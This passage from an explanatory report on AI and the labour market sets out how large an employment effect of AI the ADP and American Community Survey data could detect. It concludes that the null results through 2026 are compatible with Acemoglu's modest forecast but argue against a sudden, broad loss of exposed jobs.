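In both studies, employment in high-risk occupations ended up about 10% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in low-risk ones, using the same formula as for the payroll data. The early scores had some success in identifying occupations that would do relatively badly, but they were much less useful for predicting how many jobs would disappear. Many of the declining occupations, such as switchboard operators, had been losing jobs for decades.

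### How large an effect the data could detect

A study that finds nothing is informative only if it would probably have found an effect that mattered. By a standard rule of thumb, the true effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error for a study to have an 80% chance of finding it statistically significant. Applying the rule to the published estimates gives these limits for the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations:

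| Data | Standard error (points) | Smallest gap a study would probably detect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ADP, ages 22–25 | 3.6 | 10 |
| ADP, ages 22–25, allowing for education | 5.3 | 15 |
| ADP, ages 41–49 | 3.2 | 9 |
| American Community Survey, young workers, 2022–24 | 1.7 | 5 |

The gap for young workers in the ADP data has grown by about 5 points a year, so it would have taken about two years to become detectable. After allowing for education, it has grown by about 2.5 points a year, so it would take about six years to reach the 15-point detection limit. Even without that adjustment, a gap growing by 1 point a year would take ten years to become detectable. In practice it could take longer, because occupations diverge for many reasons and the standard errors tend to grow with time.

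The effects Acemoglu expects would still be too small to detect. Suppose firms automated 4.6% of the economy's work over ten years, all of it in the more exposed half of jobs, and cut employment in proportion to the hours saved. Employment in that half would fall about 9 points behind the other half after ten years, but less than 4 points behind after four. The null results up to 2026 are therefore compatible with his forecast and with somewhat larger effects. They are evidence against a sudden, general loss of exposed jobs, because a gap of 10 or 15 points among workers of all ages would probably have been detected by now.

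Larger samples could reveal smaller effects but not show whether AI or something else is hurting young graduates. To investigate the cause, researchers have begun to compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider this promising but warn that firms do not adopt AI at random. If growing firms adopt it first, their hiring could make AI appear to increase employment even where it replaces people.
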